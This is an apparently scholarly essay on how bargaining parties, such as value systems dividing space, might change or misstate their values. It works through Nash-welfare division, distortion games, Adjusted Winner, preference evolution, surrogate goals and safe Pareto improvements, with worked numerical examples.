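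This works for values that resemble tastes, but few moral commitments are like that. If A wants to protect living planets, and most of them are in the near region, ceasing to care about them does not protect them. A's original values concern what happens to the planets, not how satisfied A is. Voorhoeve adds that someone who ranked values only by how easy they were to satisfy could not be truly committed to any cause. The same would be true of an agent that always shifted its values to wherever there was least competition.

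### Values that are not yet settled

A may lose nothing by its original values if those values were never settled. Suppose A's commitments are vague enough to allow any weight on the near region from 0.3 to 0.7. Half of both regions is worth 0.5 under all these weights, while the whole far region is worth anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, so neither share is definitely better for A. If A settles on a weight of 0.6, A and B each get 0.5, but if it settles on 0.4, each gets 0.6. A has a good reason to choose 0.4, and it had no earlier weight that would make this choice a mistake.

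If A is merely uncertain about what it values, it should try to find out. Suppose A thinks its real valuation is equally likely to be (0.8, 0.2) or (0.4, 0.6). The average is (0.6, 0.4), so simply deciding to prefer the far region would still be an expected loss. If A investigates first, the Nash-welfare division gives A 0.667 and B 0.5 in the first case, and both of them 0.6 in the second, so A can expect 0.633 and B 0.55. Neither has given anything up, and both expect to gain, as London and Mohseni's theorem about reflection would suggest.

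Elster accepts that learning of this kind is different from adaptation. One way to tell them apart is to put the person back in their old situation, where a preference that came from adapting may revert but one that came from learning usually stays. He therefore thinks it reasonable to give more weight to people who have tried both alternatives. But he warns that experimenting has a drawback, because someone brought up alternately in the city and the countryside might have less character, despite being better informed.

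A party that wants to keep learning must also be careful about what it treats as its original values. Everitt and colleagues note that if learning changes an agent's utility function, a realistic agent will want to turn itself into one that does not learn. Any later revision is a loss when judged by its current function. To avoid this, A would have to value whatever it would discover on reflection, and treat (0.6, 0.4) as only its best guess.

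### Values chosen for a successor

A might keep its own values but create a successor that prefers the far region. The successor has never valued anything else, so getting the far region is no loss by its original values.

But A's reasons for refusing to change itself are also reasons not to create such a successor. Omohundro expects agents to create copies and proxies to promote their own goals. In the model of Everitt and colleagues, choosing a utility function for the next time step has the same effect on the future whether the later agent is considered the same agent or a new one. If A judges the future by its valuation of (0.6, 0.4), a successor that claims only the far region gives A 0.4 instead of 0.5.

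The successor's own interests are a separate consideration. A successor with the valuation (0.4, 0.6) would get 0.6, while one with A's valuation would get 0.5. But if these are two different possible beings, creating the first does not make it better off, because it would not otherwise have existed. A could still prefer to create the successor whose values are easier to satisfy, much as parents might hope their children will want things they can have. A would then be choosing to give the successor's satisfaction some weight against its own aims.

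### Accepting the loss for someone else's sake

A may also accept a loss because it cares about B. The efficiency argument has so far counted only what each party wants for its own share. Dasgupta (1982), in *Utilitarianism, information and rights*, borrows Ronald Dworkin's distinction between personal preferences, which are about one's own share, and external preferences, which are about what other people have. He notes that the two are often hard to separate.

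Suppose A values each unit of B's utility at w units of its own. If A changes its values from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.4, 0.6), it loses 0.1 by its original values and B gains 0.1, so the change is worthwhile only if w is greater than 1, meaning that A cares more about B's utility than its own. In that case, A could give B space worth 0.1 without changing its values. In the example where A starts at (0.2, 0.8) and B at (0.1, 0.9), A loses 0.3 and B gains 0.3375, so a w of 0.89 is enough. But giving B three-eighths of the far region would give B the same gain.

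A change of values has one advantage over a gift, which is that A will not miss what it has given up. Suppose A cares somewhat about being satisfied later, by whatever values it then has. It judges its share partly by its adopted values, with a weight of k, and partly by its original ones, with a weight of 1 − k. The move to (0.4, 0.6) then changes A's overall assessment by

0.2k + 0.1w − 0.1,

which is positive if 2k + w is greater than 1. With k at 0.3 and w at 0.5, A would not make the gift, and would not change its values purely for its own satisfaction. But it would change them for both reasons together.

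A longer move requires less of either concern. If A moves to (0.1, 0.9), B still gets 0.6 and the condition becomes 5k + w > 1. A would therefore make that move at k = 0.21 even if it didn't care about B at all.

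## How does this differ from changing values to capture a larger share?

A party may also change its values to get more of what it originally wanted. Suppose A starts at (0.4, 0.6) and B at (0.6, 0.4), which is where A's cooperative shift left them. The Nash-welfare division gives A the far region and B the near one, each worth 0.6 to its owner. A's values then move back toward B's. As before, a is the weight A gives to the near region:

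| a | A's share | B's utility | A's utility by original values | A's utility by adopted values | Sum by original values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | far region | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | far region | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 0.55 | far region and 1/11 of the near one | 0.545 | 0.636 | 0.5 | 1.182 |
| just under 0.6 | far region and almost 1/6 of the near one | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.5 | 1.167 |
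| 0.65 | 5/6 of the near region | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.542 | 0.833 |

In the equal-budget market, this reverses the effect of A's cooperative shift on prices. Once a passes 0.5, A starts to bid for near space again, which raises the near region's price from 1 to almost 1.2. B's whole budget then buys only slightly more than five-sixths of the near region, which B used to have to itself.

A has to stop just short of B's values. If A raises its value for near space past B's, to 0.65, it cares more about near space than B does, so the rule gives it five-sixths of the near region and none of the far region. That share is worth only 0.333 by A's original values, so A needs to know B's valuation quite precisely.

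The Nash-welfare division also limits what A can take. It guarantees each party at least half of the total worth by the values that party announces, so B cannot get less than 0.5. Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, credits the economist Joel Sobel with first noticing that this guarantee partly protects parties from each other's misrepresentations. No division that leaves B with 0.5 is worth more than 0.667 to A by A's original values, so A has captured everything B had above 0.5.

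The price argument from the previous section also limits A's gain. With two parties, the ratios of new utility to old, both measured by original values, add up to at most 2, so B's percentage loss is at least as large as A's percentage gain. B had at most 1 before and has at least 0.5 afterward, so B's ratio is at least one-half and A can gain at most 50 percent. In this example, A gains 11 percent and B loses 17 percent.

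### Three signs

This change can be distinguished from a cooperative shift by whether the other parties gain or lose, and whether the changer gains or loses by its original values and by its adopted ones. The two-party examples differ on all three measures. When A shifts cooperatively from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.4, 0.6), B gains, while A loses by its original values and gains by its adopted ones. When A moves from (0.4, 0.6) almost to (0.6, 0.4) to capture a larger share, B loses, while A gains by its original values and loses by its adopted ones.

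With a third party, the first sign can give conflicting results, and four cases show how the test then works. The first two come from the example in which A and B both want only the near region and C wants only the far one. The third is the example in which A partly withdrew from the near region, moving from (0.5, 0.5, 0) to (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) and putting the freed weight on an empty region.

The fourth case is new. It has three regions: near, middle and far. B wants only the near region, and C wants only the far one. A initially values the regions at (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) and gets the middle region and an eighth of the far one. When A's values change to (0.8, 0.2, 0), it keeps the middle region and gets three-eighths of the near one.

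| A's change | Other parties | A by original values | A by adopted values | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the near region for an empty one | B +0.5, C 0 | −0.5 | +0.5 | cooperative |
| Leaves the near region for C's region | B +0.5, C −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | neither |
| Partly leaves the near region for an empty one | B +0.111, C −0.033 | −0.067 | −0.017 | neither |
| Moves from (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) to (0.8, 0.2, 0) | B −0.375, C +0.125 | +0.063 | +0.15 | adversarial |

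The first sign is whether any other party loses, because a change that leaves even one of them worse off can't be cooperative. If someone loses, the second sign is whether A gained from that loss, judged by the values A started with. In the second and third cases A didn't, so the change wasn't adversarial, although C still has grounds for complaint. In the fourth case A's gain came from B's loss, even though C also gained.

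The third sign cannot identify an adversarial change, because A loses by its adopted values in the two-party example and gains by them in the fourth case. It is still worth checking because it shows whether A will be content with the result. For example, when A makes a cooperative shift from (0.6, 0.4) only as far as (0.5, 0.5), B gains 0.1, but A loses 0.1 by its original values and gains nothing by its adopted ones.

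### Why motive and direction are poor guides

A's motive would be a simpler test, but an unreliable one. A might leave the near region purely for B's sake and settle in C's region without having thought about C. Or it might move to an empty region only because it wants to be satisfied, without caring what happens to B, and B would gain just as much. Motives are also hard to check, and a value system that drifts over centuries may not have one.

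The direction of a change also fails to show whether it is adversarial or cooperative, even though in the two-party examples the adversarial change moves toward the rival's values and the cooperative one moves away from them. If A goes from (0.1, 0.9) to (0.4, 0.6), it moves toward B's values, but B still gets the whole near region. If A goes from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.55, 0.45), it moves much closer to B's values, and B's utility rises from 0.5 to 0.545. A loses by both standards, because it used to value near space more than B does and now values it less. When there is a third party, C, moving away from B's values can also mean moving toward C's.

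After its cooperative shift, A holds (0.4, 0.6), the valuation from which the adversarial change starts. By these new values, A could raise its utility from 0.6 to 0.667 by going almost all the way back. By its original values, going back would restore its utility from 0.4 to 0.5. A has a reason to go back by either standard, and B would then lose what it had gained. A cooperative shift is therefore not secure unless something stops A from changing again. A might be unable to change, or it might care about being satisfied later, since going back would leave it with only 0.5 by the values it would then hold.

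### Distortion games

Economists have studied the version of this problem in which parties lie about their values since the late 1970s. In a distortion game, each party announces a utility function, a bargaining rule determines the division from the announcements, and the parties judge the result by their true utilities. A lie produces the same division as a real change of values, but if A had only lied, it would value its share at 0.667 instead of 0.5.

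The models differ in what a party can distort. *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining* (Crawford and Varian, 1979) uses the simplest model, in which two parties divide a single good. Both obviously want more of it, so they can misstate only how quickly their satisfaction levels off as their share grows. Economists also use this to measure risk aversion, because someone who gets most of their satisfaction from the first half of a good will not gamble that half to win the rest.

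A party whose utility levels off early is at a disadvantage under Nash's bargaining solution. Richard Kihlstrom, Alvin Roth and David Schmeidler proved in 1981 that a party does better when its opponent is replaced by a more risk-averse one with the same preferences over the goods. Gómez gives an example that amounts to dividing one good. The first party's utility is the square root of the fraction it gets, and the second party's utility is the fraction it gets. Nash's solution maximizes the product of their utilities, which gives the first party only a third of the good.

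The first party can therefore gain by pretending that its satisfaction never levels off. Gómez reports that Crawford and Varian found that parties who may announce only risk-averse or risk-neutral utilities should claim the least risk aversion allowed, whatever the other does. Both then announce linear utilities and split the good equally. Yakar Kannai reached a similar result in 1977 for several goods, provided everyone knows how each party ranks the possible bundles.

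If the first party really became insatiable instead of lying, its share would rise from a third to a half. Its utility would rise from 0.577 to 0.707 by its original values but fall to 0.5 by its adopted values, and the other party's utility would fall from 0.667 to 0.5. These are the signs of an adversarial change, even though the first party still wants the same resource and has only become harder to satisfy. Being easier to satisfy could likewise put a value system content with one flourishing galaxy at a disadvantage. The additive valuations used so far never level off, so they don't allow this kind of change among risk-averse and risk-neutral values.

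Risk aversion does not always weaken a bargainer. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, showed that it can help a party when an agreement could leave that party worse off than no agreement, because the party may need better terms before it will accept the risk. Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, found that bargaining strength depends on how a party feels about bad outcomes, including a breakdown of the talks. A party can be more averse than another to every risk that excludes the very worst outcomes and still be the tougher bargainer.

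Gómez also drops the restriction to risk-averse announcements. In his example, the first party may then get anything from a quarter to a half of the good. Whoever commits to an announcement first can choose among these outcomes. A real, visible change of values might serve as such a commitment.

### When parties can distort what they want

A's adversarial change alters which resources it wants, not how quickly it is satisfied. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, studied a game in which two parties dividing several goods can misstate both which goods they want and how quickly they are satisfied, and can propose how to break ties. He found that for a class of bargaining solutions that includes Nash's, every constrained equal-budget market outcome for the parties' true utilities is an equilibrium outcome. In an equilibrium, neither party could do better by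 changing its announcement alone. "Constrained" means that neither party may plan to buy more of a resource than exists.

In the running example, A's true values are (0.4, 0.6) and B's are (0.6, 0.4). In one such equilibrium, both parties announce (0.5, 0.5). B is sure of a share worth half the total, measured by B's announced values, so A can't get a share worth more than half by that measure. By their true values, the best such share is the far region for A and the near region for B. If they propose this division to break the tie, both get 0.6, which is what they would have got by announcing their true values.

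But this is only one of many equilibria. If both announce (0.4, 0.6), the best share B can have is the near region and a sixth of the far one, which is worth 0.667 to B and leaves A with 0.5. If both announce (0.6, 0.4), A gets 0.667 and B gets 0.5. Any common announcement between these two is also an equilibrium, and all of them lead to divisions that are efficient by the true values. When both sides manipulate, they lose little or nothing in total, but the manipulation can determine who gets the surplus.

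Actually changing their values would be worse for A and B. If both really adopted (0.5, 0.5), each would get 0.5 by their new values, and there would be no joint surplus by those values. They would also have no reason to insist that A get the far region and B the near one, because any equal split would suit them equally well. If the rule gave each party half of both regions, each would also get only 0.5 by their original values.

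Kıbrıs (2002), in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, extends Sobel's results to parties that already own goods and to any number of parties, assuming everyone prefers having some of every good to going without any one of them. Equilibria in which all parties announce additive values lead to market outcomes for the true utilities, but manipulated outcomes in general can be inefficient. Lahiri, in *Fair Allocations and Distortion of Utilities*, extends Sobel's finding to two-party games in which the rule picks a division that is fair under the announced utilities.

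*Nash Social Welfare Approximation for Strategic Agents* (Brânzei, Gkatzelis and Mehta, 2016) bounds the loss from strategic behavior under the Nash-welfare rule. The loss is measured in the geometric mean of the parties' true utilities, which is highest under the honest Nash-welfare division. With additive valuations and any number of parties, the mean in any equilibrium is at least half of that maximum. If the n parties have equal budgets, each also gets at least 1/n of the value it places on all the resources together. In the worst cases, the honest mean is at least 1.44 times the equilibrium mean. The loss is much smaller in the running example, where the mean falls from 0.6 to 0.577 when one party takes the whole surplus.

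Brânzei and colleagues also study a market in which feigning interest in a resource costs money. In this market, the Trading Post mechanism, each party spends its budget directly on the resources instead of announcing valuations, and each resource is divided in proportion to what the parties spent on it. The researchers point out that a party can then affect a resource's price only by spending money on it. In the running example, however, this protection eliminates most of the surplus. In one equilibrium, each party spends 60 percent of its budget on its preferred region and 40 percent on the other, and receives the same percentages of those regions, for a utility of 0.52.

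### Adjusted Winner

Steven Brams and Alan Taylor proposed Adjusted Winner, a two-party procedure that people have used in divorce settlements. Each item first goes to the party that announces the higher value for it. The party that is ahead then hands over items, or fractions of them, starting with those the two parties value most nearly alike, until both have the same utility by their announced values. In *The Adjusted Winner Procedure*, Aziz, Brânzei and colleagues (2015) prove that this is equivalent to maximizing the lower of the two utilities while splitting at most one item, so it is a version of the egalitarian rule.

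They also show that imitation is close to the best strategy. For any margin, however small, there is a pair of announcements where neither party could gain more than that margin by changing its own. In this pair, one party tells the truth and the other announces almost the same valuation. The honest party can't do better, because its imitator is guaranteed half the total as measured by nearly the same weights. The imitator gets whatever it likes best within its half. This is the same move as A's adversarial change, and by symmetry either party can make it.

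An exact equilibrium may not exist. If the announcements differ, a party can do better by moving its own closer to the other's. If they coincide, a fixed tie-breaking rule can leave one party with a reason to move away again. Exact equilibria do exist if one party can choose the order of the tied items. Aziz and colleagues prove that these equilibria are efficient and envy-free under the parties' true values, and that total utility is at least three-quarters of what honest announcements would produce.

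Their worst case shows that an adversarial change can take far more from one party than it gives the other. Suppose A values the near region at 0.01 and the far region at 0.99, and B values them the other way around. If both announce their values honestly, each gets 0.99. If A instead announces B's valuation and breaks the ties, A keeps the far region and takes almost half of the near one. By their true values, A gains 0.005 and B loses 0.49, about a hundred times as much.

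The sum of utilities does not always fall, though. In another of their examples, A values the near and far regions at (0.5, 0.5) and B values them at (0.6, 0.4). Adjusted Winner gives A the far region and an eleventh of the near one, which gives each party 0.545. If B announces (0.5, 0.5) and breaks the ties, it gets the whole near region. B then has 0.6 and A has 0.5, and the sum rises from 1.091 to 1.1, because the near space that moves from A to B is worth slightly more to B than to A.

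If B really adopted (0.5, 0.5) and got the same share, that share would be worth only 0.5 by its new values. The change would still count as adversarial by the three signs, even though it raises the sum measured by the original values. B would have had no reason to change under the Nash-welfare rule, which would have given it the whole near region anyway.

### Which change would selection favour?

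A and B have so far chosen their changes deliberately. But over long periods, values might spread or die out according to how much space their holders control, whether or not anyone is satisfied. Suppose all regions are the same size. A's adversarial change increases its holdings from 1 region to about 7/6 and cuts B's to 5/6. When a party leaves a shared region for an empty one, both it and the rival it leaves behind go from half a region to a whole one.

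| Change | A's holdings | B's holdings | A's part of all the space held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, two parties | 1 → 7/6 | 1 → 5/6 | 50% → 58% |
| To an empty region, A and B only | 1/2 → 1 | 1/2 → 1 | 50% → 50% |
| To an empty region, with C holding the far one | 1/2 → 1 | 1/2 → 1 | 25% → 33% |

If values spread in proportion to absolute holdings, moving to the empty region is far better for A because it doubles what A has. If only relative size matters, moving gives A no advantage over B, because B doubles too, but both gain on C. The adversarial change gives A an advantage over B, which could matter more if the two later fight for control.

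A cooperative shift loses this appeal when there is no empty region. When A and B both hold (0.6, 0.4) and have half of each region, each controls one region's worth of space. After A moves to (0.4, 0.6), each still controls the same amount, so selection by holdings neither favours nor disfavours the shift. It would then favour A moving most of the way back, because A would gain another sixth of a region. Selection therefore favours cooperative shifts while there is unclaimed space to move into, and may favour adversarial ones when that space runs out.

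However, the adopted values are the ones that spread. An adversarial change gives A more space but leaves it with a valuation almost identical to B's. If A's descendants divide new regions later, they will claim near space as eagerly as B's do. Judged by its original values, A would gain in one division, but its descendants would not promote those values in any later one. Lying about its values would avoid this problem because A would still hold the original ones.

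Economists who study the evolution of preferences have modelled a similar process, in which people act on distorted preferences but selection depends on their actual payoffs. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2004), in *What to Maximize if You Must*, prove that in almost every game, and for almost every family of distortions, some degree of distortion benefits the player by changing what opponents do. A process in which higher actual payoffs lead to faster growth will not eliminate such distortions. The published version (2007) adds that people who maximise their actual payoffs need not prevail even when others observe preferences imperfectly.

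A's adversarial change fits this pattern if A's holdings are its payoff. A small move from (0.4, 0.6) brings no benefit, because B keeps the near region until a passes 0.5. A somewhat larger move gives A more space, but one that goes past B's values cuts A's holdings to five-sixths of a region. The theorem shows that some distortion increases the payoff, but not that the distortion must be adversarial. Coming to want an empty region also increases holdings.

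Heifetz and Segev (2004), in *The evolutionary role of toughness in bargaining*, model people who enter negotiations with a bias toward toughness. An opponent who can see the bias adjusts to it, which may increase the tough person's actual payoff. For one class of bargaining procedures, Heifetz and Segev find that selection leads to a moderately tough population. Too much toughness would presumably make people miss deals that would have benefited them.

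Tough bargaining can be very wasteful when a whole population adopts it. In *On the evolutionary stability of 'tough' bargaining behaviour*, Poulsen (2003) studies a two-stage game in which both sides demand part of a surplus, and finds that tough bargainers survive selection even though almost all of the surplus may be lost. In the ultimatum game, where one side makes an offer and the other accepts or rejects it, selection eliminates toughness unless the proposer can see that the responder is committed to rejecting low offers. An adversarial change of values likewise works only if the division rule depends on A's new values. Otherwise, A gets the same share as before.

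Later work questions whether wasteful preferences would last. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* describes the objection that newcomers could copy the behaviour of an inefficient population when dealing with its members and cooperate with each other. The newcomers would do as well as existing members when dealing with them, and better among themselves. In the case of value systems, a group could bargain hard with outsiders while its own members spread out over different resources. But telling the two kinds of partner apart takes effort, and the paper argues that the cost of learning and carrying out such strategies may play a critical part in which ones survive.

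### Bargaining by original values

B could defend itself by treating A, and any successor A creates, as if they held A's original values. If A changes its values from (0.4, 0.6) to almost (0.6, 0.4), the division still uses (0.4, 0.6), so A gets the far region and B the near one, as before. A has no reason to make the change, because it gains nothing by its original values and its share is worth only about 0.4 by its adopted ones.

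The same policy blocks the cooperative shift. If A moves from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.4, 0.6), the division still treats both parties as holding (0.6, 0.4), so B still gets 0.5. If each party gets half of both regions, A also gets 0.5 by both its original and its adopted values, so nobody gains.

Many other divisions are equally good by (0.6, 0.4). One of them gives A the far region and a sixth of the near one, which is worth 0.667 by A's adopted values and still 0.5 by its original ones. If A's adopted values were allowed to break the tie this way, A would benefit, but B would still have only 0.5, so it would have no gain to thank A for.

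Trade could restore the gain. Once A and B each have half of both regions, A can swap its near space for B's far space, and both then have 0.6 by their current values, the same outcome as the cooperative shift under the ordinary rule. After an adversarial change, trade would not help A in the same way, because B already has the near region and can refuse any exchange that would leave it worse off. B can therefore protect itself by using A's original values to set the shares and A's adopted values in any later trade. If B insisted on the original values in the trade as well, it would turn down an exchange that helped it.

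B could instead accept A's new values only when no other party would be worse off than under the old ones. B would then accept A's move to an empty region and reject its move into C's. B would also reject A's partial withdrawal from the near region because it leaves C worse off by 0.033, although B would gain more than three times as much and might try to compensate C.

All these policies require B to know what A originally valued. If A changed its values before B was watching, B would mistake the distorted values for the original ones. If A changed them several times, B would also have to choose which past values to use. For example, suppose A shifts cooperatively from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.4, 0.6) and then moves partway back. B keeps its gain if it treats (0.4, 0.6) as original, but using (0.6, 0.4) would let A take that gain back.

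A strict policy also penalises honest learning. If A examined its commitments and found that it had wanted far space all along, B would still give it a share based on its earlier mistake. B could make an exception for discoveries, but then A would have a reason to present every change that benefits it as a discovery.

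## Can a change of values leave every original value better off?

A change of values can leave every party better off by its original values if the parties would otherwise waste resources. No such gain is possible if they would divide the resources efficiently, but rivals do not always do so. Fighting can cause waste, and so can strictly requiring a division in which no party prefers another's share.

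Suppose A and B both value the far region at 0.4 and the other region at 0.6, and they fight over the two. They are equally strong, the winner takes everything that survives, and the fight destroys a fraction w of the total, so each can expect 0.5(1 − w). If A instead comes to prefer the far region and settles for it, A gets 0.4 and B gets 0.6 by the values they both started with. B is better off than if they had fought, whatever the value of w, and A is better off if w is greater than 0.2. At w = 0.3, for example, each could expect only 0.35 from fighting.

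The threshold is higher when both parties care more about the near region. If each gives that region a weight b of at least 0.5, the far region is worth 1 − b to A, and A gains by moving only if w is greater than 2b − 1. With weights of (0.9, 0.1), the fight would have to destroy more than 80 percent of everything for A to gain by moving, while with weights of (0.5, 0.5), any loss is enough.

### Why not simply split everything?

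A and B could agree to split both regions equally. This would give them 0.5 each, destroy nothing and require no change of values. A should prefer it to the 0.4 it gets from moving. Even if B insisted on the whole near region, A could hand it over and keep its values. A change of values is worth the loss to A only if something stops the parties from making or keeping such an agreement.

A and B might be unable to keep to an equal split because attacking first is an advantage. Suppose the first to attack wins with a probability of 0.8, and the fight destroys 30 percent of everything. Attacking first is then worth 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, which is more than the 0.5 each would have under an equal split. Both therefore have a reason to attack, and if each is equally likely to strike first, each can expect only 0.35. Giving B the near region would not help, because A would then have 0.4 and an even stronger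 reason to attack.

A real change to (0.4, 0.6) solves the problem. A now values the far region at 0.6, which is more than an attack would bring, and B values the near region at 0.6, so it has no reason to attack either. By their original values, A gets 0.4 and B gets 0.6, instead of 0.35 each. This works if the first attacker's chance of winning is between about 71 and 86 percent. Below that range, neither party would break an equal split. Above it, B would attack even if it had the whole near region. B must also be able to see that A has changed, or it may attack out of fear.

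Overconfidence is a different obstacle. Suppose attacking first brings no advantage, but A and B each wrongly believe they have an 80 percent chance of winning. Each expects 0.56 from a fight and rejects an equal split. A's change of values would again make both prefer peace, and A would actually gain by its original values. But A thinks it would be giving up 0.56 for 0.4, so it has no reason to change its values until it corrects its estimate. Once both correct their estimates, they can agree on the equal split.

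### Compromise instead of winner-takes-all

*Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) considers reasons why rivals fight when they could have compromised, including differing estimates of who would win. Its main example has deep ecologists and animal welfarists racing to build the first artificial general intelligence, which would let the winner impose its values on the future. The deep ecologists want to preserve ecosystems, including the suffering in them, while the animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering, even if this means eliminating most wildlife habitats. Victory is worth 100 to either side and defeat is worth 0. Each has a 50 percent chance of winning, so the expected value for each is 50.

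They could instead agree to eliminate 60 percent of suffering wild animals, starting with the ones the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals do not depend on. They would keep some of everything and add lifelike robots and simulations that do not suffer. If both sides value this outcome at about 60, each gains about 10.

Nobody's values change in this example. The two sides gain because their priorities already differ. The ecologists care more about diversity and majestic animals than about the number of termites. A and B, by contrast, want the same things in the same proportions, so if their valuations are additive, a compromise can only spare them the losses from fighting.

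Tomasik points out that compromise has a further benefit for parties with diminishing returns. Someone who mainly wants one immortal copy of themselves would much rather have a small guaranteed share than a small chance of everything. Increasing returns have the opposite effect. If an agent values a mind by the square of its size, half of all matter is worth only a quarter as much to it as all matter. It would prefer a 50 percent chance of winning everything to a guaranteed half, unless the fight destroyed more than about 29 percent of the matter.

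A strong party may also refuse an equal split. Tomasik expects compromises to reflect each side's chance of winning, whether or not this seems fair. If B had a 75 percent chance of winning at w = 0.3, it could expect 0.525 from a fight, while A could expect only 0.175. A's move to the far region would give B 0.6 and A 0.4, more than double what A could expect from a fight. But A could get the same 0.4 without changing its values, by accepting two-fifths of both regions.

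In another of Tomasik's examples, Farmer Joe supports slavery and does not want anyone to persuade him otherwise. Opponents of slavery might offer him a couple of extra shirts to let them try. Because his side has almost no chance of winning, the trade could leave Joe better off by his original values even if he ends up agreeing with his opponents.

Compromises may be particularly hard to enforce in space. Tomasik calculates that representatives from across the Virgo Supercluster would need 110 million years to meet at its centre and send their decisions home. Whoever controls a distant galaxy could then break the agreement and destroy any inspectors. He suggests dividing the resources before the first probes leave, or keeping a balance of factions in every galaxy so that they can restrain each other. A real change of values would need no inspectors while it lasted. But Tomasik doubts that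 agents can keep learning for billions of years without their goals changing. If he is right, adopted values would be no more dependable than a promise.

### Surrogate goals

Threats are another source of waste, because someone who makes a threat may have to carry it out. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* proposes that an agent limit the damage by adding a surrogate goal to its values, so that others threaten this goal instead of what the agent originally cared about. Suppose Alice wants money but cares even more about survival. She could come to care strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. Bob, who would have threatened to kill her unless she paid, would then threaten to make the sphere instead. If she refused to pay and he made it, she would lose nothing she originally valued.

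Suppose Bob demands something worth 0.1 to Alice and threatens to destroy something worth 0.4 to her. She gives in 80 percent of the time, and otherwise he carries out the threat. Her expected loss is 0.08 from giving in and another 0.08 from threats that Bob carries out. If he instead makes a threat involving the sphere, which she has come to hate as much as the original loss, she gives in as often as before and Bob gains as much as before. She still loses 0.16 by her adopted values, but only 0.08 by her original ones. By contrast, when A's cooperative shift starts from an efficient division, A loses by its original values and often gains by its adopted ones.

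Since nobody else cares about the sphere, Alice's new goal moves her values away from everyone else's. But she still wants the contested things just as much, so she leaves others no more of them than before.

One of the conditions Baumann sets for a surrogate goal is that it should not interfere with Alice's other goals when nobody is threatening her, so he chose a kind of sphere that hardly ever occurs. Alice could also care only about spheres that someone makes to carry out a threat, but she would then need to distinguish threats from offers of trade, which Baumann considers quite difficult.

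The surrogate goal must also be separate from the original one. If Alice's surrogate goal were to prevent murder, Bob could target both goals with one death threat. Even if her surrogate goal is to prevent the sphere, he might threaten both goals to put more pressure on her. Baumann suggests that Alice hate larger spheres more, so that Bob can increase the pressure by threatening to make a bigger one instead of threatening her original goal.

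Bob has to believe that Alice's values have changed. If he doesn't, he will threaten her life as before, and she will be no worse off than if she had kept her old values. But once she has changed, she has a reason to hide it, because nobody will threaten her with a sphere if they don't know she hates it. Baumann therefore thinks it is easier to announce the change before making it.

Finally, threatening Alice should remain exactly as attractive to Bob as before. If her change makes threats less profitable, he may punish her for it by attacking her original goal. If it makes them more profitable, she will face more threats and lose more by giving in. The right balance may change with the price of platinum, and it may differ for each person who could threaten her.

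### How surrogate goals can fail

Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* identifies two main obstacles, the first of which is private information. Suppose Bob would lose either 1 or 3 units of utility by killing Alice, depending on how other people would react, and only he knows which. If he would lose 2 by making the sphere, he will still threaten her life whenever he would lose only 1 by killing her. If he would lose only 0.9 by making the sphere, the threat would be deflected in both cases, but Alice would also be a more attractive target than before. If she knew how much Bob would lose by killing her, she would need only the smallest concession to make him prefer the sphere. Baumann (2019) develops a quantitative model of this problem in *Surrogate goals and private information*.

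The other obstacle is that people infer what others want from how they behave. Alice constantly avoids danger, so Bob can see that she wants to live. But an ideal surrogate goal does not affect her everyday behaviour, so that behaviour gives him no evidence that she has it. She could convince him by spending money on preventing spheres, but that money would no longer serve her original goals. Baumann suggests that AI systems could avoid this problem if designers made the systems' goals visible to everyone.

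Leaving every original value better off gets harder when many people adopt surrogate goals. Alice's relatives also want her to live, so a death threat puts pressure on the whole family. If they all choose different surrogate goals, a threat to make a sphere affects only Alice, and Bob may return to threatening her life. If people with different original goals all choose the same surrogate goal, each becomes exposed to threats meant for the others. Baumann proposes that everyone match original goals to surrogate goals so that similar goals stay similar. But some people might do better by choosing a rarer surrogate goal that attracts fewer threats.

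A surrogate goal may not last either. Once Alice hates the sphere, she has a reason to protect herself from threats to create it, either by adding another surrogate goal or by deleting the first. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky considers this objection decisive. Baumann replies that Alice could also come to value keeping her new values, though he admits it is unclear how she could commit to this. A's cooperative shift has a similar weakness, because A may be able to gain by changing back.

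Baumann also considers a more ambitious version, in which Alice's surrogate goal is to prevent something she originally wanted. For example, an agent that wanted as many paperclips as possible might come to hate green ones, so that its enemies would make green paperclips to harm it. Every threat they carried out would then be good by its original values. Baumann thinks this version is particularly fragile.

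### Safe Pareto improvements

Parties can use the same idea in negotiations by changing the goals of whoever negotiates for them. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) studies parties that appoint representatives and can restrict the representatives' options or give them new goals. New instructions are a safe Pareto improvement if, by the parties' own values, every party is certain to end up at least as well off as it would if the representatives were told to play the original game as well as they can. The parties do not need to estimate how likely their representatives are to reach any particular outcome.

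In Oesterheld and Conitzer's main example, the countries Aliceland and Bobbesia both want a desert that contains oil. Each chooses whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. If only one country has an army, it gets 5 and the other gets −5, so both raise armies. If both then demand the desert, they fight a war worth −3 to each.

Suppose the two parliaments tell their representatives not to raise armies, and to treat a clash between unarmed demands as if it were worth −3. Each instruction applies only if the other country gives the same one. The representatives now face the same choice between demanding and refraining, with the same payoffs by the goals they have been given. They should therefore choose as they would have with armies, but for the countries a clash is now harmless:

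| The representatives' choices | Payoffs with armies (Aliceland, Bobbesia) | Payoffs under the new instructions, by the countries' own values |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both refrain | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The argument assumes that the representatives never choose an option that is worse for them whatever the other side does, and that removing such options does not affect how they play. It also assumes that they play games with the same structure in the same way. If each representative would have demanded the desert with a probability of one-quarter, which is an equilibrium of the original game, the new instructions raise each country's expected payoff from 0.75 to 1. Neither country does worse under any other probabilities.

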